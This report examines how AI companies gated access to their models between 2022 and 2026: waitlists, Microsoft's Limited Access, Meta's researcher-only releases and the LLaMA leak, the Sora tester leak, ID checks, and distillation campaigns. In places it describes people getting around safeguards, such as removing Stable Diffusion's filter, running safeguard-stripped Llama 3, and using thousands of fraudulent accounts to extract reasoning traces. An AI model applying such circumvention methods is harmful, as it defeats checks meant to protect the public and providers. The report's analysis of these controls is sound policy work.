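In August the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. People with a good gaming graphics card could run it at home and remove its safety filter from the code.

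From then on, OpenAI's waitlist could do little to stop a determined forger. It still delayed everyone else, including the artists and businesses OpenAI wanted as customers. The filters inside DALL·E 2 remained more useful, because many casual users won't install other software to get around a refusal. They also kept OpenAI's own service from producing images the company had banned.

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to everyone the following month. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributed this to stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and did not mention competitors. But OpenAI's researchers had been thinking about competition since the spring. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that some of them were excited to release DALL·E 2 because "others were catching up".

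That remark and the timing make it plausible that Stable Diffusion hastened the opening. It can't explain the whole expansion, because OpenAI's invitations to a million people began a month before Stable Diffusion's release. DALL·E 2 had more than 1.5 million users when the waitlist ended and more than 3 million by 3 November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

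### Microsoft checked the customer and the use

While OpenAI was removing access restrictions, Microsoft was adding them, first to Custom Neural Voice, a service for creating synthetic voices. Customers such as the insurer Progressive used it for their advertising characters. Microsoft then modeled its controls on face recognition on the ones for that service, according to *Microsoft Restricts Custom Voice and Facial Recognition AI Access*, from the news site Voicebot.

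From 21 June 2022, new customers had to apply to Microsoft before using its tools for identifying a person from their face or verifying that two images showed the same person. The policy, called Limited Access, also covered celebrity recognition, speaker recognition and the advanced features of Custom Neural Voice. Existing customers would lose access if they were not approved by 30 June 2023. Anyone could still use the software that finds a face in a picture and checks details such as whether it is blurred.

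Microsoft withdrew some features from general use, including those that claimed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explained that experts did not agree on how to define emotions, and that such predictions could lead to people being stereotyped or unfairly denied services. Microsoft kept the features for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for people with disabilities.

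Microsoft set two conditions for Limited Access. The customer had to be "managed," meaning it worked directly with a Microsoft account team, and it had to choose its purpose from a list and keep to it. Microsoft rejected applications from personal email addresses and could ask customers to verify their details again. OpenAI had let developers describe any product in their applications, and individual programmers could be approved.

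Microsoft's stated aim was responsible use. The managed-customer rule helped with that, since an account team was likely to know who the customer was and whether its stated purpose made sense. But the rule also favored Microsoft's established business clients, because Microsoft was not accepting requests to become a managed customer. Access therefore depended as much on a business relationship as on risk, and a small firm with a harmless use could be rejected where a large firm with the same use would be accepted. It is unclear whether Microsoft wanted that result.

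In November 2021, Microsoft began selling OpenAI's models on its cloud through the Azure OpenAI service, which was initially invitation-only. Microsoft chose customers with well-defined uses and planned to adjust its safeguards based on their experience. In Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for the cloud business, explained that the company took these precautions because models trained on internet text can pick up vulgar language, racial stereotypes and personal information.

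In January 2023 Microsoft announced the "general availability" of Azure OpenAI Service, but customers still had to apply and describe their intended use, according to Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access*. Besides safety, Packt's *Azure OpenAI*, a guide for developers, lists high demand and upcoming changes to the product as reasons for the limits.

By then a developer Microsoft rejected could sign up with OpenAI and use GPT-3 without registering an app. Microsoft's gate therefore protected its own service and reputation more than it kept anyone from the model. That may be why it suited corporate customers, who were paying for security and support as well as the model.

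Customers who wanted to change the content filters or abuse monitoring had to register separately under Limited Access, so Microsoft was already vetting customers to decide who could have weaker safeguards. Microsoft was still applying the policy to new models in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came to Azure and customers had to register and meet Microsoft's criteria to use it, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*.

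### The queues for Bing and GPT-4

Microsoft was less demanding with consumers. When it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, it put users on a waitlist but did not ask what they planned to do with it. Users could move up the queue by making Microsoft's browser and search engine their defaults. Changing these settings would not have made anyone a safer user, which is good evidence that Microsoft was also using the queue for marketing. Microsoft dropped the waitlist in May.

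OpenAI put the GPT-4 API behind a waitlist in March 2023 and said it would admit developers gradually to balance capacity with demand. In July it opened GPT-4 to existing API customers with a record of successful payments, and planned to raise usage limits as more computing became available. A payment record gave OpenAI some assurance that an account belonged to a real customer, though it did not prove who was using the card.

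## Who were the trusted testers and approved researchers, and did the limits hold?

While OpenAI and Microsoft worked through their queues, other early users got access through credentials or invitations. Meta gave model weights to people who could show they were researchers. Google and OpenAI let chosen testers use models that stayed on the companies' own computers. Both kinds of limit failed at least once. Meta's LLaMA model spread across the internet about a week after its announcement in 2023, and Meta could not get the copies back. When a group of testers opened OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to the public in 2024, OpenAI shut off that access in about three hours.

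### Meta's approved researchers

On 3 May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that performed about as well as GPT-3. Anyone could download smaller versions, up to 30 billion parameters. Meta reserved the full model for academics, industrial research labs, and people affiliated with government or civil society. The license prohibited commercial use.

Meta wanted outsiders to be able to study the internals of a large model. *OPT* (2022), Meta's paper on the model, points out that API customers never get the weights, so they can learn little about how a model works. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argues that this lack of access held back work on bias and toxicity and left the defense against misuse to the few organizations that could afford such models. Rowan Zellers had made much the same complaint about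 GPT-2. Meta chose a noncommercial license to "prevent misuse", but did not explain which misuse it meant.

More than 4,500 people and institutions asked for the model in under three months. They wanted to use it for work such as moderating online platforms, translating less common languages and designing proteins. By 26 July, Meta (2022) had admitted 668 "entities" in 49 countries. About 300 were universities and 80 were industrial labs, and Meta did not describe the other 290 or so. It gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address that matched a university or industrial lab, and described their planned research in detail. Meta then checked each form by hand for consistency and accuracy before sending a download link.

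These figures don't give a rejection rate, because Meta was still admitting people and one institution could have sent several requests. They suggest that Meta looked at applicants more closely than OpenAI had for GPT-3, when OpenAI mainly reviewed the product. But Meta's checks ended when the download began, and Solaiman's warning about gated downloads applied from then on.

### LLaMA's week behind the gate

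On 24 February 2023 Meta offered a newer model, LLaMA, to the same groups under another noncommercial license. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised to decide applications case by case but did not explain how it would choose among eligible people.

Meta designed LLaMA for researchers without much computing power and released it in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. At the common size of two bytes per parameter, the weights of OPT-175B fill about 350 gigabytes, compared with 130 for the largest LLaMA and 14 for the smallest. Meta's code for running OPT-175B needed 16 data-center chips. Yet LLaMA matched or beat GPT-3 and other much larger models on standard tests, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The lower hardware requirements that helped small university labs also made LLaMA easier to run for anyone else who obtained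 the files.

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a download link for LLaMA on a message board, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public.

Meta acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". This left open whether an approved researcher had shared the files or someone had obtained them under false pretenses. The company stood by its approach and planned to keep releasing tools to approved researchers, Nellis reported for Reuters in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*.

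This kind of gate gets weaker as it admits more people, because a single leak defeats it. Careful screening would lower the risk from each person but would not solve this problem. As an invented example, assume each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting the file out. With 668 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁶⁶⁸, or about 49%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. Meta has not published the number of people it approved for LLaMA, but it later reported more than 100,000 requests, so even a strict selection could have produced a very large group.

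Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all". The public still had little access to the model, but any malicious actor who looked for it could find it. From then on, Meta's application form mostly held back people willing to follow the rules.

### The senators' letter

Three months later, on 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that access to weights helps researchers find flaws and can prevent a few companies from dominating AI. But they complained that Meta should have expected the leak and seemed not to have assessed its consequences.

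The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked whether Meta was tracking what people did with LLaMA, including fraud and spam on its own platforms, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. Either option would have given researchers less freedom to inspect the model, but it would have let Meta cut off anyone who broke the rules.

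The senators wanted answers by 15 June, but Meta does not appear to have published a reply. The public therefore still can't tell how strictly Meta chose who got access, which makes it hard to judge whether a better version of the same controls could have delayed the leak. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. The experts in that article worried that the letter would threaten open-source AI in general.

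### What people did with the leaked model

Most of the harms people discussed in 2023 were predictions. CyberScoop expected that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation with little skill, but would need to retrain it for more specialized abuse. The senators found it "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model.

The senators had much less to report about actual misuse. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which deceives the other person but is far less serious than the organized fraud the senators feared. Their other example was a faulty research demonstration. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and took it offline soon after its release because it gave false and troubling answers.

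The senators also reported that LLaMA would write a note from a fake son asking for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. The comparison is good evidence that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but it does not show that any fraudster had used it. The senators acknowledged that criminals were already misusing ChatGPT for phishing and malware despite its refusals.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the senators' subcommittee that July. He considered the risks from open models released up to then "relatively limited", according to the U.S. Senate transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-108*. This concession is somewhat more credible because his company sold access to a closed model and he was warning Congress about open ones. He was much more worried about the models he expected in two or three years, especially their possible use in biology.

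A well-documented case of political misuse came later and involved a different model. In September 2025, Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, reported that a Russian influence network called CopyCop was probably writing articles with two versions of Meta's Llama 3 that had their safeguards removed. According to the report, *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, the network ran the models itself instead of relying on Western AI services. That meant no AI company could close its account. But Meta had released Llama 3 openly, so the case is evidence about open weights in general and can't show that the 2023 leak caused harm.

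Private misuse of LLaMA would have been as hard to see as private misuse of GPT-2, so the small number of known cases doesn't mean that there was little misuse. However, the leak can be blamed for only a limited share of any misuse that did occur, because Meta gave a better model to nearly everyone four and a half months later.

### Llama 2 and the end of researcher-only access

In June 2023, soon after the senators' letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a commercial version. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and business use.

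Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because many outside developers could test the models and fix problems together. Meta had also prepared more for this release than for LLaMA. Internal and external testers had tried to provoke harmful answers, and Meta used the results to train the chat versions. Blumenthal acknowledged at the July hearing that the second release had better safety documentation, but suspected that business interests were driving Meta's decisions.

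The new conditions applied mostly to how people used Llama 2. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported that users could not break the law with it, or harass, mislead or defraud people. Such rules give Meta grounds to complain or sue if it learns of a violation. One condition did depend on who the user was, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license from Meta (Fortune, 2023). The license also barred people from using Llama 2 to improve other language models. Both clauses seem meant to protect Meta from competitors rather than to prevent misuse.

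The evidence that the leak forced Meta to open up is circumstantial. The leak made restriction less useful, and the large number of requests showed that many people wanted the model, but Meta also had commercial reasons. Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote just after the leak that Facebook was using open access to distinguish itself from its rivals. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

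### Google's testers and OpenAI's Voice Engine

Google kept its early chatbots on its own computers. In May 2022 it announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its conversational model, LaMDA. The app offered a few narrow demonstrations, including a conversation meant to stay on the subject of dogs, and let users report bad answers. From August, people in the United States could register, and Google admitted them in small groups, so access soon worked more like a waitlist than an invitation.

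Google was more selective with Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023 it opened Bard to "trusted testers" to get feedback on the quality, safety and accuracy of the answers. Six weeks later it started a public waitlist in the United States and Britain, and in May it dropped the waitlist and expanded to 180 countries and territories. Six weeks is long enough to find many wrong or offensive answers but probably too short to study effects on society. Google had a strong reason to hurry because ChatGPT was already public.

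Google used selected testers again that December for Gemini Ultra, the largest of its new Gemini models. These customers, developers, partners and safety experts tried the model before its public release in February 2024, when Google also renamed Bard "Gemini".

OpenAI moved more slowly with Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. When OpenAI described it in March 2024, only a small group of partners could use it, including an education company and a maker of software for health workers. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also added a hidden watermark to the audio to trace recordings.

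The public could already hear Voice Engine in ChatGPT's preset voices. OpenAI restricted only the ability to copy a new voice, which a fraudster could use to impersonate a relative or a bank customer. It could therefore sell the preset voices while withholding voice copying. Meta could not withhold dangerous uses of LLaMA in this way once it had handed over the model's weights. A year after announcing Voice Engine, OpenAI had still not released voice copying to the public.

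### Sora's testers open the door

When OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024, it invited two groups to try it. The first were red teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful material. The second were visual artists, designers and filmmakers, who would advise on making Sora useful for creative work, according to *Skapa video från text*, the Swedish version of OpenAI's announcement.

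The *Sora System Card*, OpenAI's own account of the red teamers' work, describes testers in nine countries who tried more than 15,000 video generations between September and December 2024 while OpenAI adjusted the safeguards. At launch, OpenAI limited Sora to adults and restricted uploads of people's faces.

The artists' role was less clear. OpenAI said they had no obligation to use Sora or give feedback, but had to use it responsibly and keep details confidential during development, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Some of them came to believe that OpenAI mainly wanted their names for publicity. On 26 November 2024, a group of testers published a way for anyone to use Sora, along with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords".

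*OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the artists, whom OpenAI had invited as testers and creative partners, felt that the program was mostly publicity and that the company was using them to persuade others that Sora was good for artists. They also objected to needing OpenAI's approval for everything they made. OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had helped it set priorities for features and safeguards, and that it supported them with free access, grants and events.

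More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*. People could sign without having used Sora, so the number measures sympathy for the protest better than dissatisfaction among testers. But the complaint about approval matters for the value of the testing, because if a company decides which results the public sees, outsiders can't tell whether the testers were impressed or the company held back the failures.

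The public could use Sora for about three hours before OpenAI shut it off, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. OpenAI seems to have suspended all the early testers, including those who had nothing to do with the protest. Goldman noted that a leak of the model's code and weights would have been far more damaging. The protesters had instead shared a connection to OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could cut that connection so that nobody could make new videos, but it could not remove the ones people had already saved.

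| Date | Who could use Sora |
| --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Red teamers and selected artists, designers and filmmakers |
| 26 November 2024 | Anyone, for about three hours; then OpenAI paused early access |
| December 2024 | Adult subscribers in supported countries, with limits on uploads of people |
| September 2025 | Invited users of a new version, Sora 2 |
| 26 April 2026 | No one through the website or app, which OpenAI closed |

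The protest was easy for OpenAI to notice because the testers announced what they had done. A tester who quietly shared an account with a few friends might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Hosting a model lets the developer end unauthorized access once someone notices it, but doesn't guarantee that only the chosen people use the model, as the unauthorized use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed in 2026.

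What Amodei said about uncontrolled releases at the 2023 hearing applies to LLaMA. When a company releases a model that way, he said, "It is entirely out of your hands", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*.

OpenAI eventually closed Sora to everyone for reasons unrelated to the leak. The service used a lot of scarce computing power, and the company wanted to focus on fewer products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the end date for the API, five months after the website and app closed, and advises users to export their videos.

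## Why did API customers have to show government ID from 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking API customers for a government ID before they could use some of its newest models. OpenAI said it did this because a small minority of developers were breaking its usage policies. Journalists and developers suspected that it also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on OpenAI's answers (distillation). The two reasons overlap, since OpenAI's terms forbid distillation by competitors. The features OpenAI restricted suggest that it had both in mind.

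### How the check worked

OpenAI called the new status "Verified Organization". On the day it went live, a developer posted a walkthrough on OpenAI's forum under the title *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. The steps were:

1. Add a payment method to the organization's account, even if the account already has credit.
2. Follow a link to Persona, an outside company that verifies identities, and accept its terms.
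3. Photograph a government-issued ID with a phone or other camera.
4. Take one or more selfies, which Persona compares with the photo on the ID and checks for signs of a live person.

The ID had to come from a country where OpenAI offered its API, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Singh reported that OpenAI accepted IDs from more than 200 countries, but that developers had to start the process to find out whether their country was included. OpenAI also warned that some organizations would not be eligible, but did not list the criteria. Those organizations could keep using the models they already had and check again later. OpenAI said it might eventually open the restricted models to everyone without verification.

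Despite the name, the check at launch verified only one person's identity. The published terms did not require proof that this person worked for the organization, or that the organization was a real business. The research firm Forrester had expected developers to prove their affiliation, according to its *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*.

### What verification unlocked

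OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason through a problem before answering, on 16 April 2025. The image generator gpt-image-1 followed on 23 April, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Access to these models depended partly on a customer's usage tier, a level from 1 to 5 that OpenAI assigns mainly by past spending.

| Model or feature | What customers could do without verification |
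| --- | --- |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | No access in usage tiers 1 to 3; access for many customers in tiers 4 and 5 |
| Streaming with o3 | Unavailable, even to some tier 5 customers |
| Reasoning summaries for o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini | Unavailable to most customers |
| gpt-image-1 (April 2025) | No access, even for some tier 5 customers |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Access to the model, but without streaming or reasoning summaries |

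With streaming, the answer appears word by word as the model writes it. A reasoning summary is a short account of the steps the model took before answering.

Developers worked out many of these rules from error messages. In *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, a customer in the highest tier could get normal answers from o3 but could not stream them. In a forum thread on gpt-image-1, another top-tier customer reported an error when requesting an image. An unverified developer posted a similar error after requesting GPT-5's reasoning summaries in *How to extract GPT-5 reasoning summaries with @langchain/openai?*.

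Some customers could skip the check for o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI already trusted them. OpenAI's support staff explained in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* that the company had "trust groups", mostly tier 4 and 5 customers who also did well on measures such as account age and billing record. OpenAI had similarly used payment history when it opened GPT-4 to existing customers in 2023.

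### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's original check covered only a person, but by November 2026 the company could ask for business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product. Advertisers, for example, needed only the business check. OpenAI could compare a company's documents with business registers or tax records, ask how the company planned to use OpenAI's products, and screen it for compliance risks.

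The identity check had also become stricter. A person could now verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI did not mention being able to verify again after 90 days. It could also block access after repeated attempts. It accepted passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards, residence permits and work permits, but only as physical documents.

OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, in a copy from August 2026, says developers may need to complete verification before using GPT Image models. OpenAI had removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from the API in May 2026 and recommended GPT Image models instead. A developer who refuses verification may therefore have no OpenAI image model to use, although in 2025 OpenAI had presented verification as a way to get additional models.

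### Misuse or competition?

In April 2025, OpenAI publicly explained the requirement as a way to "mitigate unsafe use of AI" while keeping advanced models available to most developers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* noted that the company had already published several reports on malicious users, including some it linked to North Korea. A developer who has shown a passport has more to lose by writing malware with o3, and ID checks make it easier for OpenAI to keep a banned person from opening another account.

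OpenAI may also have wanted to stop competitors from distilling its models. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's. OpenAI responded that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through the API in late 2024. These were suspicions, but OpenAI introduced the ID check only a few months later.

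Answers that show the reasoning are especially useful for distillation, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. The restriction on reasoning summaries is therefore the best evidence for the second motive, since a summary would help a rival lab but add little for a scammer, who mostly needs the finished text.

OpenAI's guide says the check is there to ensure responsible use, and gating gpt-image-1 fits that motive because people can misuse a good image generator to make fakes. The streaming restriction is harder to interpret, because streaming gives a rival almost nothing that it couldn't get by waiting for the complete answer. Perhaps OpenAI wanted to be able to screen a whole answer before an unverified customer saw any of it, but this is a guess. Developers in a forum thread on GPT-5's streaming rule could not find an official explanation.

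*We need to talk about org verification*, a developer's open letter on the forum, argued that the ID check was really aimed at distillation and that a well-funded state-backed group would get past it anyway. The letter concluded that OpenAI was invading ordinary customers' privacy for nothing. That goes too far, because a check can make copying slower and more expensive without stopping it. But the letter is right that an ID check is most likely to put off individuals with small budgets, who couldn't afford to distill a leading model.

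### Anthropic's 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public account of distillation. Published on 23 February 2026, ten months after OpenAI introduced its check, it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
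| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek, the company at the center of the 2025 dispute, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. Even a small number of exchanges can be valuable if the prompts are well chosen. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards when training another model, so that it learns to produce answers that score well.

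Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence". It relied on IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic's post did not include the records that outsiders would need to check it. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports US limits on chip exports to China. It presented the campaigns as a further argument for those limits.

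The figures help explain why a developer would limit how often one ID can be used. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for one busy customer. If every account needed its own ID, a company would have to find thousands of people willing to show theirs. The limit would be less of an obstacle to a campaign as small as the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

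Anthropic responded mostly by detecting suspicious patterns and sharing information with other companies. It also strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it said were the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September the number of exchanges attributed to Alibaba had reached 151 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

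That month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

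Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong or badly explained. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, though they don't refute the general accusation.

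If the advisory is broadly right, OpenAI's check did not end the distillation of its models. The agencies report that StepFun, another Chinese company, distilled several versions of GPT-5 in late 2025 and early 2026, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. These cases are weak evidence about how well the ID check worked, because developers could use GPT-5 without verification if they gave up streaming and summaries. The agencies recommended three immediate actions to AI companies: detecting suspicious activity, subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence. They did not include ID checks.

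### How the accused companies replied

None of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

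In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied to referees at the journal Nature the earlier suspicion that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used in training could have contained text written by AI.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied in the summer of 2026, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls this the Chinese government's first direct response. The ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and reflected a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that distillation could not explain the quality of Chinese models, because they had appeared too soon after their American rivals.

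Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a short gap between two releases doesn't rule out distillation, though it does limit how much of the newer American model a rival could have copied. The argument about double standards is stronger as a complaint about fairness than as a denial, because those who make it accept that distillation is common in the industry.

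### Limits by country and ownership

OpenAI had already tried to keep Chinese developers off its API by location. China was not on its list of supported countries, but some developers there had been using the API anyway, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking their traffic. The ID check added a second barrier by requiring an ID from a supported country. Read literally, this requirement excluded Chinese IDs even when their holders were abroad.

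A rule based on location or nationality misses a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Singapore, whose staff hold Singaporean passports. In September 2025 Anthropic addressed this by extending its ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that governments in those regions can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Hacker News (2026) quotes "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as the grounds for prohibiting use from China.

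The 50% threshold makes the rule clear but still allows companies in which Chinese owners hold a large minority stake. Enforcing it also requires evidence that an ID check doesn't provide, because an engineer's passport doesn't show who owns the engineer's employer. Company records can help, and OpenAI was asking for them by late 2026.

These rules exclude people because of where they are or who owns their company, so a Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory face the same ban. That may be reasonable if the developer cannot tell them apart or believes the state could take over either one's access, but the ban is a poor indicator of what an individual customer intends to do with the model.

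### What went wrong for developers

Within days of the launch, developers complained that Persona's links had expired and that OpenAI's page would not generate new ones. One developer submitted a blurry photo of a driver's license, and the old link then blocked a second attempt. Persona's support staff sent people back to OpenAI, where some waited days or weeks for an answer. A customer in Poland had only digital versions of an ID card and license, which OpenAI did not accept.

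Other developers passed Persona's check and were still refused. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, Mike L (2025) described getting a confirmation from Persona on 8 August 2025, followed by a refusal from OpenAI with no reason and no chance to retry. OpenAI's support staff had earlier written that an organization could fail because it had triggered an "integrity flag", even if the ID was valid, which probably explains cases like this. OpenAI therefore decided whether to give an organization access separately from Persona's identity check.

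Keeping the criteria secret makes some sense, since a detailed explanation would also help people who intend to misuse the models, but it prevents honest customers from correcting mistakes. OpenAI's staff promised to make eligibility more transparent and said they could make manual exceptions in rare cases. They also looked into individual complaints. When one customer reported sending incorporation papers and several IDs without success, support staff replied that the account had been approved on 11 August. The November 2026 rules are less flexible. Customers can't get a manual override or further details about a decision, and retries or appeals are possible only in some cases.

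The 90-day limit also affected people with more than one legitimate account. A developer who had verified a personal account could not use the same ID for a business, and OpenAI's staff suggested using another ID or waiting until the 90 days had passed. In another case, posted by ryanlldridge, a developer had submitted a screen capture instead of photographing the physical document. A reply to the post explained that a rejected attempt could make an organization ineligible to try again.

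Many developers objected to the check even when it worked. The open letter quoted a Persona policy of deleting measurements of a user's face when verification ends, or within three years of the user's last contact with the company. The letter's author assumed that Persona kept the ID images forever, but the quoted passage gave no retention period for them. The author also found that Persona's business customers could retrieve ID records through its software, so OpenAI could have had access to more than a pass or fail result.

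A commenter replying to the letter raised the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which sets strict conditions for using biometric data. If a company relies on consent, people must be free to refuse. The commenter, who was not a lawyer, doubted that customers were free to refuse when refusing meant losing access to a model. OpenAI could answer that its other models remained available, but this is a weaker answer for customers who have built a product around a restricted one.

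Some users found the process less objectionable. A developer in *New GPT Image Model in the API* finished in under a minute and considered it only slightly more invasive than having an ID scanned at a shop. A later poster in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* suggested that many people might approve of keeping o3 away from malware makers, but was uncomfortable with know-your-customer checks. Forum posts cannot show how often verification failed, because people are much more likely to post when something goes wrong.

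### Did other providers follow?

In August 2025, developers on the forum recommended Google and Anthropic as alternatives that did not ask for ID. Some planned to switch, so OpenAI may have lost some honest customers because of the check, though probably few large ones. Microsoft already required customers to apply for some services, but its checks focused on the customer's business and intended use.

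Anthropic moved closest to OpenAI's approach. In 2026 it introduced ID checks for "a few use cases", also through Persona, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The checks also apply to some users of its chatbot. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicted that the move might lead Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to tighten access further, but that it could also make their services harder to use.

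## When are ordinary chatbot users asked to prove who they are?

Most people can still use Claude or ChatGPT without showing an identity document. The companies ask individuals for proof in three situations: when a user may be too young, when an account looks suspicious, or when a law requires a check. These checks are separate from OpenAI's ID check for API customers and from the vetting of security researchers. Companies did not design them to stop cyberattacks or weapons development, so the checks should not be judged on whether they prevent either.

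### Claude's identity checks

Anthropic began testing ID checks on a limited sample of Claude users in April 2026, according to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Anthropic says it may ask for ID when someone uses "certain capabilities", during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety or compliance measures. These categories are too vague for users to predict whether they will have to verify.

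A user needs a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs such as mobile driver's licenses. By August it had added a business check, which requires an organization's legal name, address and registration number as well as a person's ID.

Persona, the contractor that OpenAI also uses, collects and holds the images. Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems, but its staff can open them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the data or share it for marketing. In June, Anthropic allowed Persona to use the data to improve its own fraud prevention, so Persona could have used a user's passport photo for more than checking that user. The August wording limits Persona to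 providing and supporting "verification and fraud prevention", which may or may not be narrower.

Users who pass the check can still be banned. Anthropic's June page listed reasons for banning someone from Claude after verification, including signing up from an unsupported location and being under 18. A genuine passport can therefore lead to a ban if it shows that the user is 17.

### The privacy policy of July 2026

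Anthropic may ask users to confirm their age or identity to keep its services "safe and secure", according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The change took effect on 8 July 2026 and applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to business plans or the API. The data can include a facial geometry template, a set of measurements for matching a selfie to the photo on an ID.
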